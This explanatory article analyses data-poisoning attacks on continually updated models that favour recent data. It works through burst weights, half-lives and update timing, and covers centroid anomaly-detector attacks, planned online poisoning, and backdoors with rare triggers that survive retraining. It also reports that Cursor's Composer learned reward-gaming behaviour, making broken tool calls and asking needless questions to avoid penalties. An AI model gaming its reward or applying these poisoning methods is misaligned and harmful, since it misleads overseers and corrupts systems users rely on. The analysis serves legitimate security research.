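# Poisoning attacks that exploit recency weighting in continually updated models

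## How deployed models are updated and why recent data counts for more

Data poisoning means adding or altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Unlike an input written to fool a finished model, poisoning changes the model itself, so it affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. In the simplest case, developers train a model once on a single dataset, and the attacker has to tamper with that dataset. But many commercial systems, including spam filters, fraud detectors, recommenders, trending lists and some coding assistants, are continually updated models, whose parameters or scores keep changing after deployment as new data arrives.

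Many of these systems also give recent data more weight than old data. Recency weighting is any rule or training procedure that has this effect. Engineers use it to keep models current as the world changes. It may also help an attacker, because a small amount of well-timed data could change the model more than the same data would as part of a large archive. But the attacker's data also ages, so the advantage might not last.

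### Four ways to update a model

A company can train a spam filter once, on a fixed collection of labelled mail, and ship it. Mail that arrives later cannot improve or corrupt the filter.

The company can instead add the new mail to its archive every month and train a fresh model on everything. A new message then counts as much as an old one, and each month's share of the data shrinks as the archive grows. If the volume of mail is steady, one month makes up a twelfth of the data after a year and a sixtieth after five years.

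Training on everything is expensive, so many teams keep the model they have and continue training it on only the newest batch, a procedure called fine-tuning. Older mail then affects the update only through the parameters the model already has. Suppose the filter receives 100,000 messages a day and an attacker sends 1,000 of them on a single day. If the company fine-tunes every night on that day's mail, the attacker's poisoning share (the fraction of the data in an update that the attacker controls) is 1 percent. If it retrains on a full year of mail, the share is below 0.003 percent. A larger share does not guarantee a larger effect, since a nightly fine-tune usually changes a model only a little, but it gives the attacker a much better starting position.

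The fastest way to update a spam filter is online learning, in which the filter changes slightly after every example, such as a message that a user marks as spam. Nobody can inspect a batch of examples before they take effect unless the operator holds them back.

Real systems often combine update methods. A company might fine-tune nightly and retrain on the whole archive every quarter. A burst, which is a set of poisoned data points that all arrive within a short period, can then affect the model quickly through the nightly update and remain as a small part of the archive used in later retraining. A slow attack, which supplies poisoned data at a low rate over a long period, depends less on the nightly update and more on how much poisoned data builds up in the archive.

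### Distribution drift

Deployed models are updated because of distribution drift, a genuine change over time in the data they handle. Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a mail filter trained on English messages may start to receive Portuguese ones, which leaves its old training data correct but incomplete. Drift is more troublesome when it changes the right answer for the same input. A message about an unpaid parcel fee may be ordinary one year and usually fraudulent the next, so a model trained on the old labels learns the wrong answer.

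An equally weighted average can badly misestimate the current fraud rate. In an invented example, 2 percent of the first 900 parcel-fee messages are fraudulent, and a new scam then raises the rate to 40 percent among the latest 100. The average over all 1,000 messages is 5.8 percent, which matches neither the earlier rate nor the current one. An estimate from the latest 100 alone is about 40 percent, with a standard error of roughly five percentage points. Using only the latest ten messages would make the estimate more current, but the standard error would grow to about fifteen points. Recency weighting is always a compromise between stale data and too little data, and the right setting depends on how fast the world is changing, which the operator has to guess.

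Ranking systems have the same problem. Google's PageRank algorithm scores a web page by the links that point to it, regardless of how old those links are, so older pages benefit from having had more time to collect them. Liao, Mariani and colleagues (2017) warn in their review, *Ranking in evolving complex networks*, that such static scores can fail badly in networks that evolve quickly, and they survey many alternatives that take time into account. They also discuss the usual assumption that a link is an endorsement from whoever made it, which they call reasonable for many systems but not always true. An attacker who manufactures links or votes relies on that assumption.

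Drift also makes poisoning hard to recognise. In the parcel example, the jump from 2 to 40 percent might come from a real scam, or from one party that sent a hundred messages and reported forty of them as fraud. The filter should adapt quickly to the real scam and ignore the staged one, but the counts are identical in both cases. If an operator makes the filter react more slowly to protect against staged data, it also takes longer to catch the real scam.

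### Open and unannounced recency weighting

In some systems the preference for new data is an explicit setting. A forgetting factor, usually written λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of each old data point whenever a new one arrives. With λ at 0.99, a data point that is 100 arrivals old counts about 37 percent as much as the newest. With a sliding window, the system uses a fixed number of data points, usually the newest, and drops the rest. Time-decayed scores, common in trending lists, reduce the value of a vote or a link as it ages, for instance by halving it every twelve hours. Liao and colleagues' survey includes both TimedPageRank, a variant of PageRank that penalises older links, and scores that count only links from a chosen period.

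Whether a system measures the age of data in arrivals or in hours affects how an attacker can exploit it. Under a sliding window of 1,000 data points, an attacker who submits 1,000 points in a minute pushes out every honest one. A forgetting factor has a milder form of this weakness because each new arrival, honest or not, reduces the weight of everything before it. Clock-based decay avoids this weakness. A flood of fake votes still raises an item's score, but honest votes for other items lose value no faster than before. Clock-based decay also steadily reduces the weight of an attacker's data, whereas a forgetting factor leaves that weight unchanged until new data arrives.

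Recency weighting can also arise without anyone explicitly choosing it. The least obvious source is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. A program can estimate an average by moving its current estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If it moves one half of the way at the second observation, one third at the third, and so on, the result is the ordinary average, in which every observation counts equally. If it moves a constant 1 percent of the way each time, the old estimate keeps 99 percent of its weight at every step, which is the same as using a forgetting factor of 0.99. Engineers often hold the learning rate constant in a deployed system because a shrinking one would eventually leave the model unable to adapt, and this introduces a forgetting factor even if the code doesn't mention one. The equivalence is only rough for a large neural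 network, where a later example undoes the effect of an earlier one to the extent that both change the same parameters. This overlap is also why new training can damage a network's performance on earlier tasks.

Fine-tuning on the latest batch is a stronger form of recency weighting, since older data has no direct weight in the update. Web crawls can favor recent data even more strongly. A developer who keeps only the newest version of each page has, in effect, a sliding window of length one for every page. If somebody rewrites a page an hour before the crawler visits, the model will learn only from the rewritten version, even if the old text had stood unchanged for ten years.

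A security review that searched only for λ or for a window length would miss all three.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, offers an unusually well-described example of fast updating. Its coding agent, Composer, reads files, edits code and runs commands for a programmer. In March 2026 the company explained how it trains Composer on the reactions of the people using it. The method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward and less likely when they earn a low one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company first used the technique on Tab, its code-completion model, and found it highly effective.

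Each cycle starts with the live version of Composer. Software in the editor records how users respond to it, and the company turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from these interactions into reward signals. It uses these signals to calculate an adjustment to all of the model's weights. It then tests the adjusted model, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing important has got worse. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the next cycle can begin. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. Users received these versions through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

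Jackson and colleagues favour updating quickly mainly to keep training data "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Drift plays little part in their reasoning. Data from an earlier version would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each update therefore draws all or nearly all of its data from the newest few hours of interactions, so recency weighting follows from the choice of training algorithm.

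The company's own figures suggest that the loop works. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, updates of this kind to Composer 1.5 raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response delay by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the figures hold, ordinary users' reactions measurably change what the live model does, which an attacker would need to be true. The figures don't show how much a small minority of users could change it. The noisy training signal helps the company here, because it requires large batches, so any single account is a tiny part of each update.

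The same post describes two mishaps that bear more directly on security. The company at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Broken calls therefore never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching this behaviour, and they changed the reward to stop it. In both cases, flaws in how the company selected or scored data changed the model's behaviour without any outsider's involvement, and an attacker could deliberately look for similar flaws.

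Jackson and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about such exploits. They argue that real users want their work done, so an exploit that would earn a high score in a simulation soon annoys someone in production, and each one amounts to a bug report. This argument is persuasive for accidental exploits, but it depends on the people who supply the reward wanting the model to work well, and users who poison the model have a different goal.

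Cursor has changed a good deal since March. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, but the core app stayed the same, according to a company statement quoted in Ehsan's (2026) *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division jointly trained newer models in the product. One learned from trillions of tokens of recorded interactions between developers and agents, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. Reinforcement learning for a later one concentrated on problems that take many hours, according to Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7*. Neither announcement mentions live updating. People were still using Composer on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in Composer 2.5, but it is unclear whether the model still changes every few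 hours.

### The attacker's powers and aims

The usual attacker in this field can add data but cannot edit what the operator has already stored. Anyone with an account has roughly this level of access, since users can send mail, write reviews, click on videos or rate answers but cannot change other users' stored data. An attacker can add more data by opening Sybil accounts, which are many accounts run by one party that appear to be independent users. Some attackers can only guess when the next update will happen, while others can query the model every hour and see when it changes. The newest-version crawl is an exception to the add-only limit, because anyone who can edit a public page can replace the text that a developer would otherwise have collected.

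An attacker targeting a loop like Cursor's would choose the task and how to react to Composer's output. Composer would write that output, so the attacker could reward only what it produced, but they could ask for the output they intended to reward. They would not control the rule that turns reactions into rewards or the tests before release.

Attackers' aims fall into three broad groups. The crudest is to make the model worse at everything, perhaps to drive customers to a rival. A coding agent that failed at most tasks would do badly on CursorBench, so the company could hold the new version back.

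A targeted change alters the model's response to one subject, product or person and leaves most of its behaviour alone. A spammer might want the filter to pass mail from a single sender, or a software vendor might want a coding agent to recommend a particular library. General tests are much less likely to reveal such a change, since they would have to include a question on the affected subject and somebody would have to know the right answer.

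A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in a code comment. Testers do not know the trigger, and without it the model behaves normally. Honest users are also unlikely to type it, so their fresh data might do little to remove the backdoor, even in a system where that data soon erases the effects of a cruder attack.

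## How far a small burst of data can move a model

The simplest continually updated model is a running average, such as a spam filter's estimate of the share of parcel-fee messages that are fraudulent. The influence of a group of data points on an average equals their share of the total weight, so we can calculate exactly how much recency weighting increases the influence of a burst. The calculation is less exact for larger models, but much of it still applies.

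### The weight of the newest points

Suppose an attacker adds k poisoned points after N clean ones have arrived. In an equally weighted average over the full history, the poisoned points have k/(N + k) of the total weight. In a sliding window of W points, they have k/W, as long as they all fit inside the window.

A forgetting factor takes a little more work. Each arrival updates the average by the rule

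new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × new point.

The newest point enters with weight 1 − λ, and each later arrival multiplies that weight by λ. A burst of the newest k points therefore has total weight (1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1)) = 1 − λ^k. The older data gives the same result, since k arrivals reduce its total weight from 1 to λ^k and leave 1 − λ^k for the burst.

Suppose 500 poisoned points arrive after 1,000,000 clean ones. If the model weights its full history equally, the poisoned points carry about 0.05 percent of the total weight. They carry 5 percent if the model uses only the most recent 10,000 points. If it discounts older points exponentially, with λ = 0.999 per point, they carry 39 percent, nearly 800 times their share under equal weighting.

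The estimate moves by the weight of the poisoned points multiplied by the gap between their values and the clean average. If the true fraud rate is 2 percent and the attacker reports all 500 messages as fraud, the estimate rises to 2.05 percent with full history, 6.9 percent with the window and about 41 percent with the forgetting factor. A fraud label can only be 0 or 1, which limits the damage per point. A system that averaged unbounded values, such as payment amounts, would be more vulnerable, since a single extreme value could shift even the full-history estimate.

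Some of the difference between 5 and 39 percent comes from the settings, because λ = 0.999 gives a much shorter memory than a 10,000-point window. A fairer comparison uses a window of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) points, here 1,999, which matches the forgetting factor in both random error and average age of the data. The burst would carry 25 percent of the weight in that window. The forgetting factor is still more exposed because it gives the newest points the most weight, and a small burst gets almost twice the weight it would get in the matching window. A burst gets more weight in the window only if it fills more than about 80 percent of it.

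### How long the effect lasts

After the burst, each clean point multiplies the burst's weight by λ. After m clean points its weight is (1 − λ^k)λ^m, with a half-life of ln 2 / (−ln λ), or about 693 points when λ is 0.999. In the running example, the burst's weight falls from 39 percent to just under 20 percent after 693 clean points and drops below 1 percent after about 3,700. After roughly 6,700, it is lower than it would have been in the full archive.

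In the 10,000-point window, the burst keeps its full 5 percent weight until 9,500 clean points have arrived, because the window drops the older clean data first. The burst then disappears over the next 500 points. In the full archive, the burst never had much weight, but another million clean points must arrive before that weight halves.

When a half-life is measured in arrivals, its length in time depends on how quickly data arrives. A half-life of 693 arrivals takes ten minutes for a mail filter that receives 100,000 messages a day, but about ten weeks for a shop page that receives ten reviews a day. The effect of a burst therefore lasts longest where honest data is scarce, which is also where an attacker can most easily outnumber the honest data.

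A single point's weight, summed over all later steps, is (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …), which equals 1 for any λ below 1. A sliding window gives the same total, since each point has weight 1/W for W steps. Faster forgetting concentrates a point's influence into a shorter period but does not increase the total. Under full history, the total grows without limit, but very slowly. A point that arrives after a million others needs about 1.7 million further arrivals for its total to reach 1.

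A lower λ therefore doesn't help an attacker whose profit depends on the average error over many decisions, but it greatly helps one who needs the model to be wrong at one moment or needs a score to cross a threshold. Suppose the attack works only while poisoned data carries at least 10 percent of the weight. The 500-point burst stays above that level for about 1,370 clean arrivals. If the attacker spread the same 500 points evenly over 10,000 arrivals, their weight would stay around 5 percent and the attack would never work.

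A lasting shift takes much more poisoned data. Suppose poisoned data already carries weight w, and a share s of the new data is poisoned. After the next arrival, its expected weight is λw + (1 − λ)s, which equals w only when s equals w, whatever the forgetting factor λ. To hold 39 percent of the weight, the attacker must therefore supply 39 percent of all new data for as long as the effect is to last. For the mail filter, that means about 65,000 messages a day alongside 100,000 honest ones. When a model trains on its full history, reaching even 5 percent after a million clean points takes about 53,000 poisoned ones, but the attacker then needs to add little more to maintain that share.

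### From averages to trained models

As noted earlier, a constant learning rate acts as a forgetting factor. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model trained by gradient descent, where each example moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on that example.

Take a model that predicts y as θ·x, where x is a list of features and θ a list of parameters. If it minimises half the squared error with learning rate η, one training step is

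new θ = old θ + η(y − old θ·x)x.

Collecting the terms that contain the old parameters gives

new θ = (I − ηxxᵀ) old θ + ηyx,

where I is the identity matrix. Each step shrinks part of what earlier examples contributed and adds something from the new one. With a single feature that always equals 1, the matrix reduces to the number 1 − η, which takes the place of λ. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore reproduces the 500-point example exactly.

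With many features, the shrinking happens only along the direction of the current x. A message that does not contain a certain word does not change that word's parameter. Consider a word that appears in one honest message out of 10,000, and ignore the model's other parameters for simplicity. A burst of 500 messages containing the word moves its parameter 39 percent of the way to the attacker's target, as before. But honest messages now correct the parameter only when they contain the word, so the half-life is about 6.9 million messages instead of 693. A backdoor with a rare trigger can therefore survive a lot of new data even in a linear model, although the model forgets old data quickly on average.

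In a neural network or any other nonlinear model, how far an example moves the parameters depends on their current values, so no example has a fixed weight. The linear formulas still hold approximately for small changes, because a smooth model is close to linear near its current parameters. A large change can alter how the model responds to all later clean data.

A toy model with one parameter shows how badly the half-life can fail. The model predicts θ² for ordinary inputs and θ for rare ones, and the correct answer for both is 1. Training on ordinary inputs alone can settle at either θ = 1 or θ = −1. If the model starts at θ = 1 and a burst of rare inputs labelled −1 moves θ below zero, clean ordinary data then pushes θ to −1 and keeps it there. Predictions for ordinary inputs recover completely, but the model keeps giving the poisoned answer to rare inputs. In real networks, the half-life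 can also overestimate how long poisoning lasts, because training on unrelated material may overwrite a poisoned behaviour sooner than λ^m would predict.

### A detector that follows a moving average

Real security systems also use running averages. An anomaly detector can represent each network request as a point, track the centre of past requests, and flag any new request that lies too far from it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how many poisoned requests it takes to move the centre close enough to a malicious request for the detector to accept that request.

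In Kloft and Laskov's model, the detector accepts every point within a fixed radius r of the centre and learns only from those points. An operator sets the radius by hand. As usual, the attacker can only add data, but knows the algorithm and the location of the centre. They justify this last assumption by noting that anyone who can watch traffic to the same application can estimate the centre well enough.

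They compare two kinds of update. With full history, a detector that started with n points and has since received i more moves its centre about 1/(n + i) of the way towards each new arrival. With a finite memory the number of points stays at n, and each new point replaces an old one:

new centre = old centre + (new point − dropped point)/n.

In the easiest version to analyse, called average-out, the detector subtracts the current centre instead of a stored point. This is equivalent to using a forgetting factor of 1 − 1/n, so n = 1,000 corresponds to the λ of 0.999 used above.

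A point moves the centre more the further away it is, but the detector ignores any point beyond the radius. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to place each point on the edge of the sphere, on the line from the current centre to the target, and to recalculate as the centre moves. Planning several steps ahead does no better under either full history or average-out.

Let D be the displacement of the centre, measured in radii. A target six radii from the original centre needs a displacement of five. With full history, the attack points move the centre by about 1/(n + 1), then 1/(n + 2), and so on, because each one adds to the archive that the next must shift. The sum of i such steps is at most ln(1 + i/n). Turning this around, the attacker needs at least

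i = n(e^D − 1)

points, which grows exponentially with D. Under average-out each attack point moves the centre by the same 1/n of a radius, so D = i/n and the attacker needs only nD points.

| Displacement (radii) | Points needed, full history | Points needed, average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 221 | 200 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

All figures are for n = 1,000. The full-history result predates Kloft and Laskov's paper, which gives a new proof of it. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) credit the first analysis of this detector to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov call the full-history result optimistic because a detector that never discards old data cannot adjust when legitimate traffic changes.

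For nearby targets, the table shows almost no difference between the two rules. There, the size of its archive protects a full-history detector. If the detector has stored a million points, the attacker needs about 221,000 points to achieve a displacement of 0.2 radii, compared with 200 for a detector that keeps a thousand.

The linear rule is consistent with the earlier formula, in which a burst's weight can approach 100 percent but never exceed it, because the acceptance region moves with the centre. If the detector kept measuring distance from the original centre, 500 attack points would move the centre of an average-out detector with n = 1,000 by 0.39 radii, and no number of points could move it by more than one radius. Because each accepted point also shifts the boundary for the next, 500 points move the centre by 0.5 radii, and the attacker can keep moving it indefinitely.

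The same feature can make the damage permanent. After a small displacement, most honest points still fall inside the sphere and pull the centre back. Once the centre has moved by more than two radii, every honest point that was inside the original sphere is outside the new one. The detector flags those points as anomalies, and the many false alarms would make the problem easy to notice. But the detector learns nothing from the points it flags, so the half-life of 693 points no longer applies and someone has to reset the system.

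### Choosing which point to drop

Average-out is convenient because the detector only has to store the centre. The alternatives require it to store all n points and choose one to discard.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove, in a preprint with the same title, that dropping a random point gives the attacker the same expected progress, i/n. They describe dropping the oldest point, which is an ordinary sliding window, as essentially equivalent to average-out, because the attacker's choices do not affect which point leaves next. Displacement does grow linearly with a sliding window, but faster than under average-out. Once attack points fill the window, they are on average half a window old, and each was placed one radius ahead of where the centre was at the time. Because the centre is the average of these points, it must advance two radii per n points, twice the speed under average-out. Including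 the slower start, a displacement of five radii takes about 2,700 points instead of 5,000.

Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one should limit an attacker, who would mostly replace points that already resemble the attack. Kloft and Laskov's attack on this rule finds the place in the region around each stored point that would shift the centre furthest, then picks the best of these places. They simulated it on 100 random points in between 2 and 100 dimensions, with 500 attack points per run. The attack's progress was again linear. In low dimensions the rule held up about as well as full history did over the same range, but in high dimensions it was weaker than average-out. The attack takes the best single step each time, which may not produce the best possible sequence, so the rule could be even less secure than the simulations suggest.

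Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and found that about 250 dimensions captured 99 percent of the variation. Their malicious data consisted of 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a security testing toolkit.

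Kloft and Laskov then attacked a nearest-out detector trained on 250 normal requests, with every new request under the attacker's control. Replacing between 2 and 35 percent of the stored points, or about 5 to 88 poisoned requests, was enough to get each exploit accepted. The attack progressed about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which they attribute to the approximations needed to turn an ideal attack point into a plausible request. The attacker has to splice together pieces of normal traffic, for example in a part of the request that the server ignores, and the resulting requests can become conspicuously long.

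### When honest traffic pushes back

These results assume that the attacker sends everything the detector sees. Kloft and Laskov next consider an attacker who controls only a fraction ν of the traffic, with honest points continuing to arrive around the original centre. On average, attack points push the centre forward by ν/n per arrival. Honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n, and this pull strengthens as the centre moves away. The forces balance at

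D = ν/(1 − ν).

If the attacker controls 5 percent of the traffic, the centre's expected displacement never exceeds about 0.053 radii. The limit is 0.25 radii with 20 percent of the traffic and one radius with half. Moving the centre by five radii would require more than 83 percent of the traffic.

The centre's long-run average does not depend on n. A longer memory only makes the centre approach this limit more slowly and with less random variation. Kloft and Laskov describe the limit as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential effort required of the attacker under full history, although the two results rest on different assumptions. A full-history detector facing the same mix of traffic has the same limit and takes longer to reach it, so the protection comes from the honest traffic rather than from forgetting.

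The 20 exploits required only small displacements, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii, which correspond to minimum traffic shares of 5.5 to 15.2 percent. Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on an average-out detector at both ends of this range, and the theory predicted the outcomes very well. For the most distant exploit, which targets Microsoft's IIS web server, the formula gives a minimum share of 15.2 percent, and the attack succeeded at 16 percent and failed at 14. For the closest, which targets a program called ALT-N WebAdmin, the formula gives 5.5 percent, and the attack succeeded at 6 percent and failed at 4.5.

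How hard it is for an attacker to supply 5 to 15 percent of a site's traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that it could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible one. But their own recording contains 145,069 requests over ten days, so an attacker could have reached those shares with roughly 850 to 2,600 requests a day, which one ordinary computer could send.

A burst also violates the main assumption behind the limit, which is that every arriving point has the same chance ν of coming from the attacker, so that attack points are always mixed with honest ones. By the linear formula, 179 attack requests in a row would move the centre of an average-out detector that stores 1,000 points by 0.179 radii, enough for even the most distant of the 20 exploits. At the Fraunhofer site, those requests would have made up only 1.2 percent of a day's traffic. A cap on the attacker's share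 protects a model against bursts only if the operator enforces it over periods much shorter than the model's memory. Caps per contributor work only if the operator can tell contributors apart.

The traffic model has another weakness, which Kloft and Laskov go on to address. It lets honest points pull the centre back even when they fall outside the sphere, whereas a real detector would reject them. They therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe earlier state if the detector starts rejecting more than a fraction α of honest traffic. The expected displacement is then at most

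(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With 5 percent of traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5 percent, this comes to about 0.058 radii, slightly above the earlier 0.053. In their experiments, that limit was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation. For practical use, they suggest holding back incoming data, perhaps for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence.

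The honest traffic in these simulations came from a fixed pool, so it did not drift. On a live site, a new version of an application could raise false alarms just as an attack would, and the safeguard would then stop the detector from learning when it needed to adapt. The theorems concern averages, so they extend to kernel methods, which draw curved boundaries by averaging in a transformed space, but not to neural networks that learn their own features.

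### Noise, lag and exposure

When a model's memory is finite, Kloft and Laskov suggest making it large. A larger memory slows the attack in proportion, but it also slows the model's response to drift. Both effects can be calculated for a running average.

Noise is the random error that comes from averaging a limited number of points. With a forgetting factor λ, its standard deviation is √((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)) times that of a single point. Lag is the error from relying on old data. Under steady drift, it equals the drift per arrival times the average age of the data, which is λ/(1 − λ). Exposure is the weight a burst carries when it ends.

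| λ | Noise (share of one point's standard deviation) | Average age of data (points) | Weight of a 500-point burst | Half-life (points) | Weight of the same burst in a matching window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.1% | 99 | 99% | 69 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 2.2% | 999 | 39% | 693 | 25% |
| 0.9999 | 0.7% | 9,999 | 4.9% | 6,931 | 2.5% |

A longer memory reduces both noise and exposure to attack, but it increases lag. An engineer who balances noise against lag and ignores attackers will therefore choose a memory that is too short for security.

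For example, suppose the true average drifts by 1.6 percent of a standard deviation every 1,000 points. Setting λ = 0.999 then minimises the typical error from noise and lag, at about 0.03 standard deviations. If an attacker sends 500 points that each lie one standard deviation from the average in the same direction, the estimate moves by 0.39 standard deviations, about 14 times the typical error. Each of those points would hardly look unusual on its own.

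If the engineer instead chooses λ assuming that such a burst is always present, the best memory is about five and a half times as long, with λ near 0.9998. The total error during an attack falls from about 0.4 to 0.12 standard deviations, but the typical error on days without an attack roughly triples, and nearly all of it is lag. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often bursts occur and how much harm a brief error can do. Neither quantity appears in the data that engineers normally use to tune a forgetting factor.

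## Timing an attack to the update schedule

With a forgetting factor, a burst of poisoned data has the most influence at the moment it ends. An attacker who needs the model to be wrong at a particular time therefore has to end the burst shortly before then, within minutes for the busy mail filter described earlier and within weeks for the quiet shop page.

Batch updates require less precise timing. If a company fine-tunes its filter every night on the mail that arrived before midnight, a burst of poisoned mail at noon has about the same weight as one at 23:50, but a burst at ten past midnight has no effect for a day. The attacker only has to know the deadline. Sending the poisoned mail just before the deadline also gives moderators less time to find and remove it.

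The attacker can query the model after each update to see how far their last points moved it, and keep sending points until it has moved far enough. Without this feedback, they have to guess in advance how many points they need and send extra in case the guess is too low.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Control theory studies how to steer a changing system, such as an aircraft, by adjusting an input again and again. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply it to a model that learns from one data point at a time. Their attacker sees each point before the model does and may replace it with an altered version. The state of the system is the current model together with the incoming point, and the control is the altered point. The attacker tries to minimise

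total cost = Σ γᵗ (q × distance of the model from the goal at step t + size of the alteration at step t).

The weight q sets how much the attacker values reaching the goal relative to keeping alterations small. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count less. The goal might be a particular set of parameters, poor accuracy or a backdoor.

The attacker knows the update rule, the current model and all past data, but not future data. They use the past data to simulate plausible future data, plan the best sequence of alterations to it, and make only the first. When the next data point arrives, they plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

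Zhang and colleagues compare this planner with a greedy attacker, who minimises only the cost of the current step, and a "clairvoyant" attacker, who knows the whole stream in advance. In their simplest test, the model estimates the centres of two clusters, whose true values are −1 and +1. Its estimates start at −2 and +2, and the attacker wants to push them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for the greedy attacker, 1,265 for the planner and 1,256 for the clairvoyant attacker. The planner reduced the cost by about 65 percent, compared with about 7 percent for the greedy attacker, and knowing the stream in advance reduced it only slightly further.

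The greedy attacker does badly because one alteration has a small immediate effect that lasts a long time. In a plain running average with this test's learning rate of 0.01 and discount of 0.99, shifting one data point by one unit moves the average by only 0.01 at first. That effect then fades by 1 percent per step, so its discounted total is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.5. The greedy attacker counts only a fiftieth of this benefit, so it makes alterations that are far too small. The planner makes large alterations early and then small ones to hold the model near the goal.

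The same pattern appeared on ten streams drawn from real datasets. On several of them, the planner's running total was higher than with no attack for about the first 50 steps, and the benefit of its early effort appeared only later. An operator who screens for unusual data therefore has the best chance of catching such an attack near its start.

Planning requires a long enough horizon. The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven streams where it looked 80 steps ahead, but not on the three where limited computing time cut this to 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for 300 alterations on a 12-core processor, or almost five minutes per data point. That is far too slow for a busy stream, but they also used reinforcement learning to train an attack policy before the attack began. This policy needed no replanning and did nearly as well, with a cost of 1,267 in the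 cluster test.

The attacker in these experiments can intercept every data point, whereas most real attackers can only add their own. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how an attacker should spread effort over time than about how much damage someone with a few accounts could do.

### Harm at the end or throughout

The best time to attack also depends on which versions of the model the attacker wants to harm. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two cases. In the semi-online case, only the final model matters to the attacker, as when a company trains on a stream of data and then ships the result. In the fully online case, the attacker benefits from errors in every intermediate model, as with a tool that predicts share prices while it learns.

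In one study, the attacker targeted linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples, including a spam dataset. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples. One version of the attack timed a burst by searching for the best consecutive run of examples to alter. The run it selected depended on how the learning rate changed over time.

| Learning rate | Best moment if only the final model matters | Best moment if every model matters |
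|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start |
| Falls slowly (as 1/√t) | End | Start |
| Falls fast (as 1/t) | Start | Start |

A constant learning rate acts as a forgetting factor, so an attacker who cares only about the final model does best to strike late. When every model counts, an early alteration has longer to do damage. But these streams were short, and in a stream many times longer than the model's memory, the effect of an opening burst would fade and the attacker would have to keep renewing it. Even in these short streams, the most effective attack overall in the fully online case could divide its budget between an opening block and evenly spaced reinforcements.

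The fast-falling learning rate is the exception because the model hardly moves after its first few examples. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore argue that the result depends critically on those examples. All three of their attacks did more damage to this learner than to the other two. An operator who lowers the learning rate quickly to protect against late bursts may just move the weak point to the beginning. A falling rate need not have this effect, since the steps of an ordinary average also shrink as 1/t, yet every example counts equally.

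For the same budget, attacks on the final model were usually the more damaging. That favours attackers who know a release date.

### A threshold in attack strength

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, ask where a model ends up if the attack never stops. They use a standard simplification in which one model, the teacher, stands for the real world and supplies correct labels, and another, the student, learns from them. The attacker changes each label on its way to the student:

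altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × attacker's label.

The label is correct when a = 0 and is the one the attacker wants the student to learn when a = 1. Altering the label carries a penalty, C, and a lower penalty corresponds to a stronger attack.

Let d be the student's distance from the teacher, scaled so that 0 means agreement with the teacher and 1 means agreement with the attacker's target. For a linear student that trains on very large batches, a constant a eventually gives d = a. The attacker's cost per step is then proportional to Ca² + (1 − a)², where the second term measures how far the student still is from the target. The minimum is at

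d = a = 1/(C + 1).

Distance therefore changes smoothly with attack strength, but accuracy does not. Suppose the attacker wants the student to reverse every yes-or-no answer. The student's outputs are then 1 − 2d times the teacher's, so they all have the right sign when d is below one half and the wrong sign when it is above. Accuracy drops from 100 percent to zero as C falls past 1.

An operator who monitors only accuracy would get no warning before this threshold. Output size would be a better guide, since the outputs have already shrunk to a fifth of their original size at d = 0.4.

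Smaller batches help an attacker who must apply the same a to a whole batch. If P is the batch size, and the inputs follow a normal distribution, the average student under a greedy attack settles at

d = 1/(CP/(P + 2) + 1).

With C = 1, this gives d = 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. An attacker who handles one example at a time can save large alterations for the examples where they move the student most, whereas in a large batch those differences average out. Larger batches give no protection if the attacker can choose a separate value of a for each example, because d is then 0.75 at any batch size. Small batches also make the student fluctuate, so its average accuracy declines gradually around the threshold instead of dropping at once.

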